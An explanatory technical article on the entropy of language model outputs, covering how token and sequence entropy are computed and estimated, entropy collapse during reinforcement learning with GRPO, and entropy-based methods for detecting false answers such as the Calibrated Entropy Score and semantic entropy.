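# Entropy of Language Model Outputs in Generation and Reinforcement Learning

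## What is the entropy of a language model's output?

Entropy, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. A language model writes through a series of such draws. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the model repeats the computation with that piece added. The entropy of its output is low when one continuation has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many.

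High entropy can be a sign that an answer may be false. A sampling program can also compute entropy while the model writes and use it to decide how to pick the next word. Researchers track entropy during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, and often see it fall steeply within the first few dozen steps.

### From raw scores to token entropy

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks, fragments of code. A vocabulary can hold around 150,000 of them. For any text so far, the model outputs one raw score (a logit) per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Users can also set a temperature, T, which divides the scores before that step:

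$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of token $j$. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so likely tokens become likelier still, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the result at one position $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability. It is highest when every token is equally likely, reaching about 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

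Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles every score, which is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy drops to 0.35 nats. At temperature 2, the probabilities are roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. An entropy value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

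At most positions in real output, the model is far more certain of the next token than in this example. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured token entropy across more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote at temperature 1 while solving competition mathematics problems. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions.

### Surprisal, token entropy, sequence entropy and the logged average

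Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that the sampler chose. In the example at temperature 1, it is 0.36 nats if the sampler picks the most likely token and 2.30 nats if it picks the least likely. Token entropy is the average of these surprisals, weighted by each token's probability, so it is 0.80 nats whichever token the sampler picks. Wang and colleagues stress that token entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, so the same word can appear at positions with quite different entropies in a single response.

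Sequence entropy applies Shannon's formula to complete responses instead of single tokens. If $Y$ is a response to the prompt $x$, the sum runs over every response the model could possibly write. The chain rule of entropy links this quantity to the token entropies:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} H_t\right]$$

Sequence entropy is the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over all the responses the model might write. The averaging is necessary because each $H_t$ depends on the tokens before it. Extra length need not add much entropy: *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) notes that repetition can contribute almost no new uncertainty, while independent symbols contribute a constant amount per position. Length is also uncertain, and sequence entropy equals the entropy of the length plus the entropy of the text once the length is known.

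Training systems usually log the token entropy averaged over positions rather than the sequence entropy. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) observe in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that both are often called "policy entropy", although they are different. Here, "policy entropy" means the average token entropy.

Two models with the same average entropy per token can have very different sequence entropies if their answers differ in length. At 0.25 nats per token, a model that answers in 20 tokens has a sequence entropy of 5 nats, which is equivalent to an even choice among about 150 responses. A model that answers in 200 tokens has a sequence entropy of 50 nats, equivalent to an even choice among more than 10²¹ responses.

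The problem remains even when the two models' responses have the same lengths. Suppose each model writes 10 tokens half the time and 100 tokens the other half. The first model averages 0.9 nats per token in its short responses and 0.1 in its long ones, while the second averages 0.1 in its short responses and 0.9 in its long ones. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives both models 0.5 nats per token. But the first has a sequence entropy of 9.5 nats and the second has 45.5, because the second model is more uncertain per token in its long responses.

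The order of averaging also varies between papers. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) averages within each response first, as in the example. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang et al., 2025) pools all the tokens from a group of responses, so longer responses count for more. Pooling would give the two imaginary models about 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0.5 each. Absolute values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, though a steep fall during training normally shows up with either method.

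Dividing by length is still useful because a response's probability shrinks with every token, so total surprisal grows with length whether or not the content is doubtful. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) therefore uses the mean log-probability per token to keep long answers from dominating its semantic entropy score, which is the entropy over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning.

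*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) cites a result that the average surprisal of a response sampled from the model converges to the average token entropy along that response as it gets longer. Over many tokens, surprisals above and below the entropy average out. A single token or a short answer, such as a name or a date, has too few tokens for this averaging, so its surprisal can still differ noticeably from the entropy.

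### Output entropy and perplexity

Perplexity and output entropy are both based on a model's average surprisal, but they use different text. To compute perplexity, researchers average the model's surprisal at each token of a fixed passage, usually written by people, and take the exponential of that average. The average is called the log loss, or cross-entropy. Output entropy averages surprisal over text that the model produces. A model that always wrote the same sentence would have an output entropy of zero but a very high perplexity on any other text.

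Perplexity drew wider attention in late 2026, when Pachocki (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a shared measure for pacing AI capability. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic with a list of drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

If a model matched human writing perfectly, its output entropy would equal its log loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested how close real models come to this by having four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs. Log loss on the human originals stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own continuations rose, because each slightly odd token became part of the text the model was continuing. An earlier paper, *Calibration,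 Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), had found the same rise in GPT-2.

The usual ways to reduce excess output entropy are lowering the temperature and instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Cao and colleagues found that temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 and instruction tuning both lowered output entropy but raised log loss on human text. Instruction tuning also left the largest models with too little entropy for their log loss. Text tends to read as incoherent when its entropy is too high and as repetitive when it is too low. Because output entropy can fall while perplexity gets worse, neither measure can replace the other.

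"Calibration" in that title extends a more common usage, in which it means how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often the model is right.

### How researchers estimate entropy

Whoever runs the model has all the raw scores and can calculate token entropy exactly. Sequence entropy is infeasible to calculate directly, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹⁷ different 100-token responses, so researchers estimate it by sampling responses.

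One method draws several responses, adds up the surprisals in each and averages the totals. This estimate is right on average but noisy. A better method uses the chain rule. It draws the same responses but adds up the exact token entropies along them. In the three-token example, a single draw gives a surprisal of 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.70 nats around the true 0.80. The exact token entropy is always 0.80. Over many positions, this method removes much of the noise, but some remains because different draws lead to different later text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports that two to four samples were enough for a stable estimate over the stretch of text ahead. Statisticians call this method Rao-Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses it to measure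 how far one model's distribution is from another's and proves that it never increases the variance.

People who use a model through a company's API may see only part of its output distribution. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. One can estimate the entropy by rescaling the visible probabilities to sum to one, or by treating all the unseen tokens as a single token with the remaining probability. If only the top two tokens of the three-token example were visible, rescaling would give 0.53 nats instead of 0.80. The second method would give the correct 0.80 because only one token is unseen. When thousands are unseen, it gives a lower bound on the entropy, as *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) points out.

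How much entropy is missed depends on the probability of the unseen tokens. *HALT* (2026) found that the top 20 tokens covered between 95% and 99.7% of the total probability across 12 models. *AdaKP* (2026) derives a bound on the error whose main term is about 0.6 nats at 95% coverage with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. An error of that size would be large compared with typical token entropies, but it would require the missing 5% to be spread evenly across the whole vocabulary, which seems unlikely in practice.

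The loss matters less when the goal is only to rank answers by how suspect they are. The standard score for such a ranking is AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) recomputed its entropy measures for Phi-3.5-mini from the full vocabulary instead of the top 20 tokens, and AUROC typically moved by about 0.002. The largest shifts, around 0.03, came from statistics about the shape of the entropy distribution on hard mathematics problems, and in those cases the top-20 version scored higher. This check covered only one small model, but it suggests that truncation matters little for error detection.

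Getting no probabilities at all is a more serious obstacle, and it has become common with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, warns that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. On the company's developer forum, users in the 2026 thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* described inconsistent behaviour across the GPT-5 series. Some requests that asked for two or more alternatives per position failed. Others returned the log-probability of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives, which is enough to calculate surprisal but not token entropy.

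The remaining option is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and estimate the entropy from how often each answer comes back. This takes many calls, and an estimate based on simple counts of ten samples can't exceed ln 10, about 2.3 nats, however varied the model's answers are. Whoever does the counting also has to decide when two differently worded answers are the same.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

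A language model first learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the same parameters based on how well the model's own responses score. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, and the reward is that response's score.

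In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and gives a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Because the program checks only the final answer, a rollout can get the full reward even if a step in the middle is wrong, as Yu and colleagues note.

In each training step, the system draws a batch of problems and samples several rollouts for each. Xu and colleagues, for instance, use 32 problems with eight rollouts apiece. The checker scores the rollouts, and a parameter update then makes the tokens of better rollouts more probable and those of worse rollouts less probable. The updated policy generates the rollouts for the next batch.

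"Better" needs a point of comparison, and the advantage supplies it. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many RLVR systems use, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. If two out of eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight to compute the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Hao and colleagues give wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, but the advantages are the same because the formula removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

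A right rollout on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on the update, and a wrong one has a small effect. On an easy problem, where six of eight rollouts are right, the sizes swap, and the advantage is +0.58 for a right rollout and −1.73 for a wrong one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome. GRPO also clips the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded or penalised direction.

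If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Trainers therefore have a practical reason to watch policy entropy. Researchers call a rapid fall to a very low level entropy collapse. As it happens, the rollouts for a prompt become more alike, and Hao and colleagues warn that training can then stall because the advantages no longer separate good responses from bad.

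Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves, to check whether a trained model still finds solutions by varied routes. A model scores well at k = 1 by putting most of its probability on the right answer. At k = 64, a problem counts as solved even if only one of the 64 answers is correct.

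## Does uncertainty about the next word show that an answer is wrong?

False answers remain common even in the strongest models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the other 40 would give about 24 false answers and admit ignorance about 16 times. Only one model had higher accuracy on the test than Astra, so broad knowledge evidently does not stop a model from guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to tests that reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones, because a model then gains by attempting every question.

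If entropy identified such guesses, a system could withhold the answer, look the fact up or ask a person. Simple entropy scores distinguish wrong answers from right ones better than chance, but usually only modestly. The comparisons so far cover models much older than GPT-6.2.

### Turning token entropies into one score

A response has one entropy value per token, so a detector has to combine them. Detectors usually take the mean, which many papers call length-normalised entropy. Suppose a model gives an eight-token answer that ends with the name of a city. The first seven tokens have an entropy of 0.05 nats each, and the city has 1.5 nats, so the mean is 0.23 nats. If the model gives the same city in a 40-token answer, and the other 39 tokens also have 0.05 nats each, the mean drops to 0.09 nats, although the city is just as uncertain.

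The maximum avoids this dilution and is 1.5 nats in both cases. But a single harmless choice, such as whether to open with "The" or "It", can also raise it, and a long answer has more places for such choices.

A detector can also average over only the answer tokens, here the name of the city. This works well when the final answer is in a fixed place, but free prose requires first finding the words that matter. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) describes softer versions of the same idea. TokenSAR weights each token by its importance to the meaning. Claim-Conditioned Probability checks whether the alternatives to each token would change the claim.

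Log-probability scores use surprisal instead of entropy. The simplest is the answer's total surprisal, which is its negative log-probability. It grows with length, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each add up to 1.05 nats, and 100 such tokens add up to 10.5. Perplexity, which corrects for length, is 1.11 for both.

Dividing an uncertainty score by output length does not entirely remove its dependence on length. In translation tests with Llama 3.1 8B, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that the score based on sequence probability rose steeply with output length, with regression slopes between 0.45 and 0.52. Perplexity and mean token entropy, which are normalised by length, fell slightly, with slopes between −0.07 and −0.11, so normalisation seems to overcorrect a little.

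### Doubt about facts and freedom of wording

The main weakness of all these scores is that token entropy can be high either because the facts are uncertain or because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about what the Bank of Canada is expected to do with interest rates. The model assigns 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold", which gives an entropy of 0.90 nats. Here the uncertainty is about what the bank will do. If the three words were instead "raise", "increase" and "lift", with the same probabilities, the entropy would still be 0.90 nats, even though all three words mean that rates will go up.

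An answer with many natural phrasings can therefore look uncertain when its content is certain, which is the problem that semantic entropy addresses.

Even with a perfect correction for wording, entropy doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from a question with several good answers. Asked to name a French city, a model might give four cities a probability of 0.25 each. Asked for the birth year of an obscure composer, it might give four years the same probabilities. The entropy is 1.39 nats in both cases, although all four cities are correct and at most one of the years is. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty inherent in the question aleatoric.

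Comparing several versions of a model, such as ones trained with different random seeds, can help to separate uncertainty that comes from the question from uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If every version splits its probability evenly between Paris and Lyon, the uncertainty comes from the question. If one version puts all its probability on 1871 and another puts all of it on 1874, the model lacks the knowledge. Averaging the versions' distributions gives an entropy of 0.69 nats in both cases. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual versions leaves 0 for the cities and 0.69 for the years. Pesaranghader and Li point out that this method suits models with public weights, since a company's API restricts retraining.

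Test makers can avoid the problem by choosing questions with one right answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, revised ambiguous questions in the latest version of AA-Omniscience. But users also ask questions with more than one right answer, so a detector may raise more false alarms in use than in tests.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Taking the mean or maximum of a sequence of entropies discards most of the information in it. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of it with the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which needs a single answer and its token probabilities. "Hallucination" here means a factually incorrect answer.

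The method starts with a reference distribution. The researchers collect answers from a model, ask a judge (a person or another model) to mark the false ones, and pool the token entropies of the remaining answers. $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of those pooled tokens whose entropy is at most $z$. For a new answer with mean token entropy $\bar h$ and maximum $h_{\max}$, the score is the geometric mean of two such shares:

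$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

The eight-token answer above had a mean of 0.23 nats and a maximum of 1.5. If 80% of the reference tokens lie at or below 0.23 nats and 97% at or below 1.5, its CES is √(0.80 × 0.97), or about 0.88. CES uses the mean to detect a general rise in uncertainty and the maximum to detect a single uncertain token.

Villani and colleagues then treat detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new answer's entropies come from the reference distribution, and the test rejects it, flagging the answer, when CES exceeds a threshold. If the token entropies of an answer are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of flagging a right answer of $m$ tokens has an upper bound:

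$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \exp\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the mean token entropy in right answers, $\mu$ is the higher mean entropy that sets the threshold, and $d$ is the size of the vocabulary. A similar bound covers missed errors, so both kinds of mistake become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. For both to vanish, the theorem also requires wrong answers to reach token entropies that right answers never reach.

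This guarantee is weak at realistic lengths. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and $\mu$ set 0.2 nats above $\mu_0$, the bound is about 95% for a 100-token answer and falls to 5% only at roughly 5,300 tokens. If the entropies are computed from only the 20 most likely tokens, $\ln 20$ replaces $\ln d$ and about 340 tokens are enough. The median answer in the experiments was 4 to 15 tokens long, depending on the dataset.

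On synthetic answers, Villani and colleagues measured error rates lower than the bound, at 30–40% for answers of around 10 tokens and below 0.1% for answers of 1,000. But they built these answers by drawing tokens independently from a pool, so the assumption of independence was guaranteed to hold. On real answers, they found that the correlation between neighbouring token entropies stayed within the range expected from chance in 80.5% of cases. This test can miss strong correlations in short answers, since that range runs from −0.62 to +0.62 for a ten-token answer.

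Using the maximum also makes part of the score depend on length again. For correct answers that meet the independence assumption, $\hat F_0(h_{\max})$ averages about $m/(m+1)$, which rises from 0.91 at 10 tokens to 0.99 at 100.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Villani and colleagues tested CES with ten models on eight question-answering datasets, which covered trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The models were six open-weight ones with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families. Language models judged which answers were false. The medians over the 80 combinations of model and dataset were close together:

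| Score | Answers sampled per question | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding regression | 10 | 0.665 |
| CES | 1 | 0.653 |
| Mean token entropy | 1 | 0.652 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.652 |
| Kernel language entropy, three variants | 10 | 0.647–0.651 |
| Answer length alone | 1 | 0.562 |

Embedding regression uses numerical representations of the answers' text, and kernel language entropy is related to semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity between answers. CES scored higher than semantic entropy in 72% of the experiments. The average rank of CES was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best multi-sample methods, and it required about a tenth as much sampling.

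A median AUROC of 0.653 is still a weak signal. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of right answers would catch only about 23% of wrong ones. The AUROC of CES also varied widely, from 0.499, no better than guessing, for Llama-2-7B on open trivia-style questions to 0.792 for Llama-3-8B on arithmetic word problems.

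In a typical experiment, CES beat mean token entropy by only 0.007. Villani and colleagues chose their formula after comparing 44 variants on the same 80 experiments, and they held back no separate data for the final evaluation, so this small lead might not hold on new questions. Perplexity and mean token entropy also have identical AUROCs to three decimals in all 80 experiments. Two different formulas are very unlikely to match that closely, so the code may have computed one as a simple transformation of the other. In that case, CES beat one baseline rather than two.

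The correctness labels used to build the reference distribution appear to matter little. The median AUROC was the same when the distribution pooled tokens from all answers, right and wrong, and when half of its tokens came from false answers. People without labelled data could therefore use the pooled version. The results also suggest that CES's ability to rank answers comes mostly from the mean and the maximum, and that the reference distribution mainly puts them on a common scale.

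The evidence for a "fingerprint" beyond a difference in mean entropy is weaker than the title implies. The pooled entropies of right and wrong answers differed significantly in 72 of the 80 experiments, and in all 80 after the researchers subtracted each group's mean. But many token entropies are almost exactly zero. Subtracting a different mean from each group shifts these near-zero values by different amounts, which can make the two distributions differ in shape even if they didn't before.

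P(True), a method that asks the model whether its answer is right and uses the probability of "yes" as the score, did much better with some of the newer models. With GPT-4o-mini it beat CES on seven of the eight datasets and reached 0.850 on biomedical questions, against 0.698 for CES. With Llama-2-13B it never exceeded 0.59. When a model is capable enough to judge its own answers, one extra call can detect errors better than an improved summary of its token entropies.

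### How answer length distorts the grading of detectors

An AUROC depends on the labels that mark answers as right or wrong, and many studies assigned them automatically by comparing words. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris". Only one of the six words matches, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.29, and a common cutoff of 0.5 labels this right answer wrong. The reply also normally has a higher total surprisal than the single word "Paris", so a detector based on sequence probability is more likely to flag it, and the wrong label makes that count as a correct detection.

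Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such shared biases distort AUROC. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, they add noise and at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any method. If the mistakes and the score both depend on the answer's length, some detectors look systematically better or worse than they are.

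The researchers then tested eight uncertainty measures with seven grading methods, on four datasets and four models. When word overlap or embedding similarity determined the grades, counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with the established measures. When a language model graded the answers, the same counts ranked last. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the model-based graders agreed with them best. Earlier rankings that relied on word overlap, including some that favoured sequence probability, therefore deserve little trust.

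Santilli and colleagues warn that a model judge's mistakes can again inflate the result if the same model also helps compute the uncertainty score. Answer length can also carry some real information. Villani and colleagues used model judges, and answer length still outperformed CES, perplexity and mean entropy in 11 of their 80 experiments.

### Combining scores and changing the task

No single score is reliably best, so some researchers combine several. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) sample 20 answers per question and compute several measures of disagreement. They compare each measure with its values on a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. If 20 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new question on a measure, its p-value is (1 + 20)/(1 + 999), or 0.021.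 The method flags a possible hallucination if any p-value is small enough after a correction for running several tests.

With a large enough calibration set, this keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit with high probability. Unlike the bound for CES, it does not assume that tokens are independent, because it compares whole questions with each other. The same construction would work for mean token entropy. Li and colleagues report more consistent detection across models and datasets than with individual scores, but they labelled answers with ROUGE-L, so length may have affected their comparison too.

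How well uncertainty predicts hallucination can depend as much on the task as on the measure. Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 measures on three older open-weight models and four tasks: staying faithful to supplied documents, answering short factual questions, writing long factual passages, and refusing questions about things that do not exist. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. In the task with supplied documents, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the documents do not support it. Entropy may be low because the statement is true, and it would then fail to flag the hallucination.

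The ranking of the measures also changed substantially between tasks and models, although several poor ones stayed near the bottom. Some of the competitive measures ordered answers similarly even though they required very different amounts of computation. Someone with access to token probabilities could therefore reasonably start with mean token entropy, check it against a labelled sample from the intended task, and add repeated sampling only if it clearly improves the detection of wrong answers.

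## How does semantic entropy measure disagreement about meaning?

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after a program has grouped the ones that mean the same thing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one meaning and add no entropy, while "Paris", "Rome" and "London" count as three. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) revised it and tested it more widely.

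Semantic entropy targets only confabulations, which are false and arbitrary answers that change when the model answers again with a different random seed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception from its training data, because they produce no disagreement.

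### Sampling and grouping the answers

The first step is to sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 and graded only that answer as right or wrong. Semantic entropy is therefore a score for the question and doesn't depend on which answer the user sees.

The second step is to test whether two answers mean the same thing. They belong in the same group only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but not the reverse, so the two are not equivalent. Each answer is tested together with the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing.

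A second language model makes these judgements. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to label a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that its equivalence judgements were 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their experiments because it agreed well with human raters.

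The third step is to form the groups. With ten answers, the algorithm doesn't need to test all 45 pairs. It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group in turn, adds the answer to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. If the ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, this takes between 11 and 23 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers.

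This shortcut relies on equivalence being transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A model's entailment judgements aren't always transitive, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

### Two formulas for the entropy over groups

The final step assigns a probability to each group and takes the Shannon entropy. If the token probabilities are available, each answer $s$ gets a weight $w(s)$, and the probability of group $C_i$ is its share of the total weight:

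$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} w(s)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} w(s)}, \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

In principle, $w(s)$ is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the geometric mean of those probabilities, so that long answers don't receive tiny weights. They acknowledge that this choice has some empirical support but little theoretical justification.

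The discrete version needs only the text of the answers. If $n_i$ of the $M$ sampled answers fall into group $i$, then

$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, which fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. The group probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the discrete semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats. If every string counted separately, each would have a probability of 0.1, and the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Grouping removes the difference of about 1.50 nats, which came from wording.

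To apply the first formula, suppose the seven answers have a weight of 0.8 each, the two have 0.6 each and the last has 0.5. The group totals are 5.6, 1.2 and 0.5. They add up to 7.3 rather than 1, so the formula divides each by 7.3 to get probabilities of 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. The entropy is 0.68 nats, which is lower than the discrete result because the model was also more confident in the wording of the majority answer.

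The two versions detect errors about equally well. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared them on five datasets with two large models, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. It therefore matters little for this method that some companies' APIs don't provide token probabilities, although the method still requires sampling several answers.

Kuhn and colleagues' original estimator averaged the surprisals of the groups without weighting them by probability. For groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that gives 1.42 nats instead of 0.80, because a group with a single stray answer counts as much as the majority. They describe this estimator as unbiased, but an unbiased estimator would average over the sampled answers, not the distinct groups. The *Nature* version weights the groups correctly.

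*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure without a proper theoretical grounding. It derives semantic entropy from the established theory of uncertainty in classification and identifies it with aleatoric uncertainty, the kind inherent in the question. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, present semantic entropy as a way to detect a lack of knowledge, although they don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Grouping by meaning can't separate them either, because four valid answers to a request for a French city and four guesses at a composer's birth year both count as four meanings.

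### The first results and the *Nature* experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an early family of open models, with up to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, but counting the groups reached 0.79. The gap was wider on CoQA, where semantic entropy reached 0.77 and counting reached 0.66. These figures depend on word-overlap grading, which can favour some detectors because of answer length.

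The *Nature* study graded its main results with GPT-4 and checked those grades against human judgements. It used six open models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The questions came from five datasets, with 400 test questions from each:

- TriviaQA, on trivia
- SQuAD, on general knowledge from Wikipedia
- BioASQ, on the life sciences
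- NQ-Open, from real Google searches
- SVAMP, on elementary mathematics

The researchers withheld the supporting passages that come with some of the datasets because the models made too few errors when given them. They asked for one-sentence answers, which averaged 96 characters.

They compared semantic entropy with three baselines. Naive entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers without grouping them. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, here also showed it the sampled alternatives and, usually, some solved examples. The third baseline, embedding regression, is a classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROCs were:

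| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

By the same bell-curve estimate as before, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of right answers would catch about 44% of wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 28% at 0.691. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Embedding regression did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

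Farquhar and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers also included consistent errors, which it isn't designed to find. That is plausible, but they labelled answers only as right or wrong, so the results don't show how many errors were confabulations.

The study also measured accuracy when a model refuses to answer the questions with the highest entropy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the 20 questions with the highest entropy include 14 of its 40 errors. If it refuses those 20, it answers 54 of the remaining 80 correctly, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 67.5%. The area under the rejection accuracy curve averages this accuracy over all refusal rates. Semantic entropy had the highest average area of the methods tested.

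The gain from refusing can be small even when the ranking is better. Nikitin and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B Chat on the same five datasets. On TriviaQA, the area was 0.79 with semantic entropy and 0.73 with naive entropy. On BioASQ, both methods had an area of 0.90, although semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.05 higher. The area depends heavily on how often the model is right without refusing, so refusing helps little when the model makes few errors.

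Semantic entropy did not still outperform simpler scores in every later comparison. In Villani and colleagues' tests, it usually did worse than the single-answer Calibrated Entropy Score. Grouping answers by meaning may have helped less there because the answers were probably shorter than those in the *Nature* study, so their wording could vary less.

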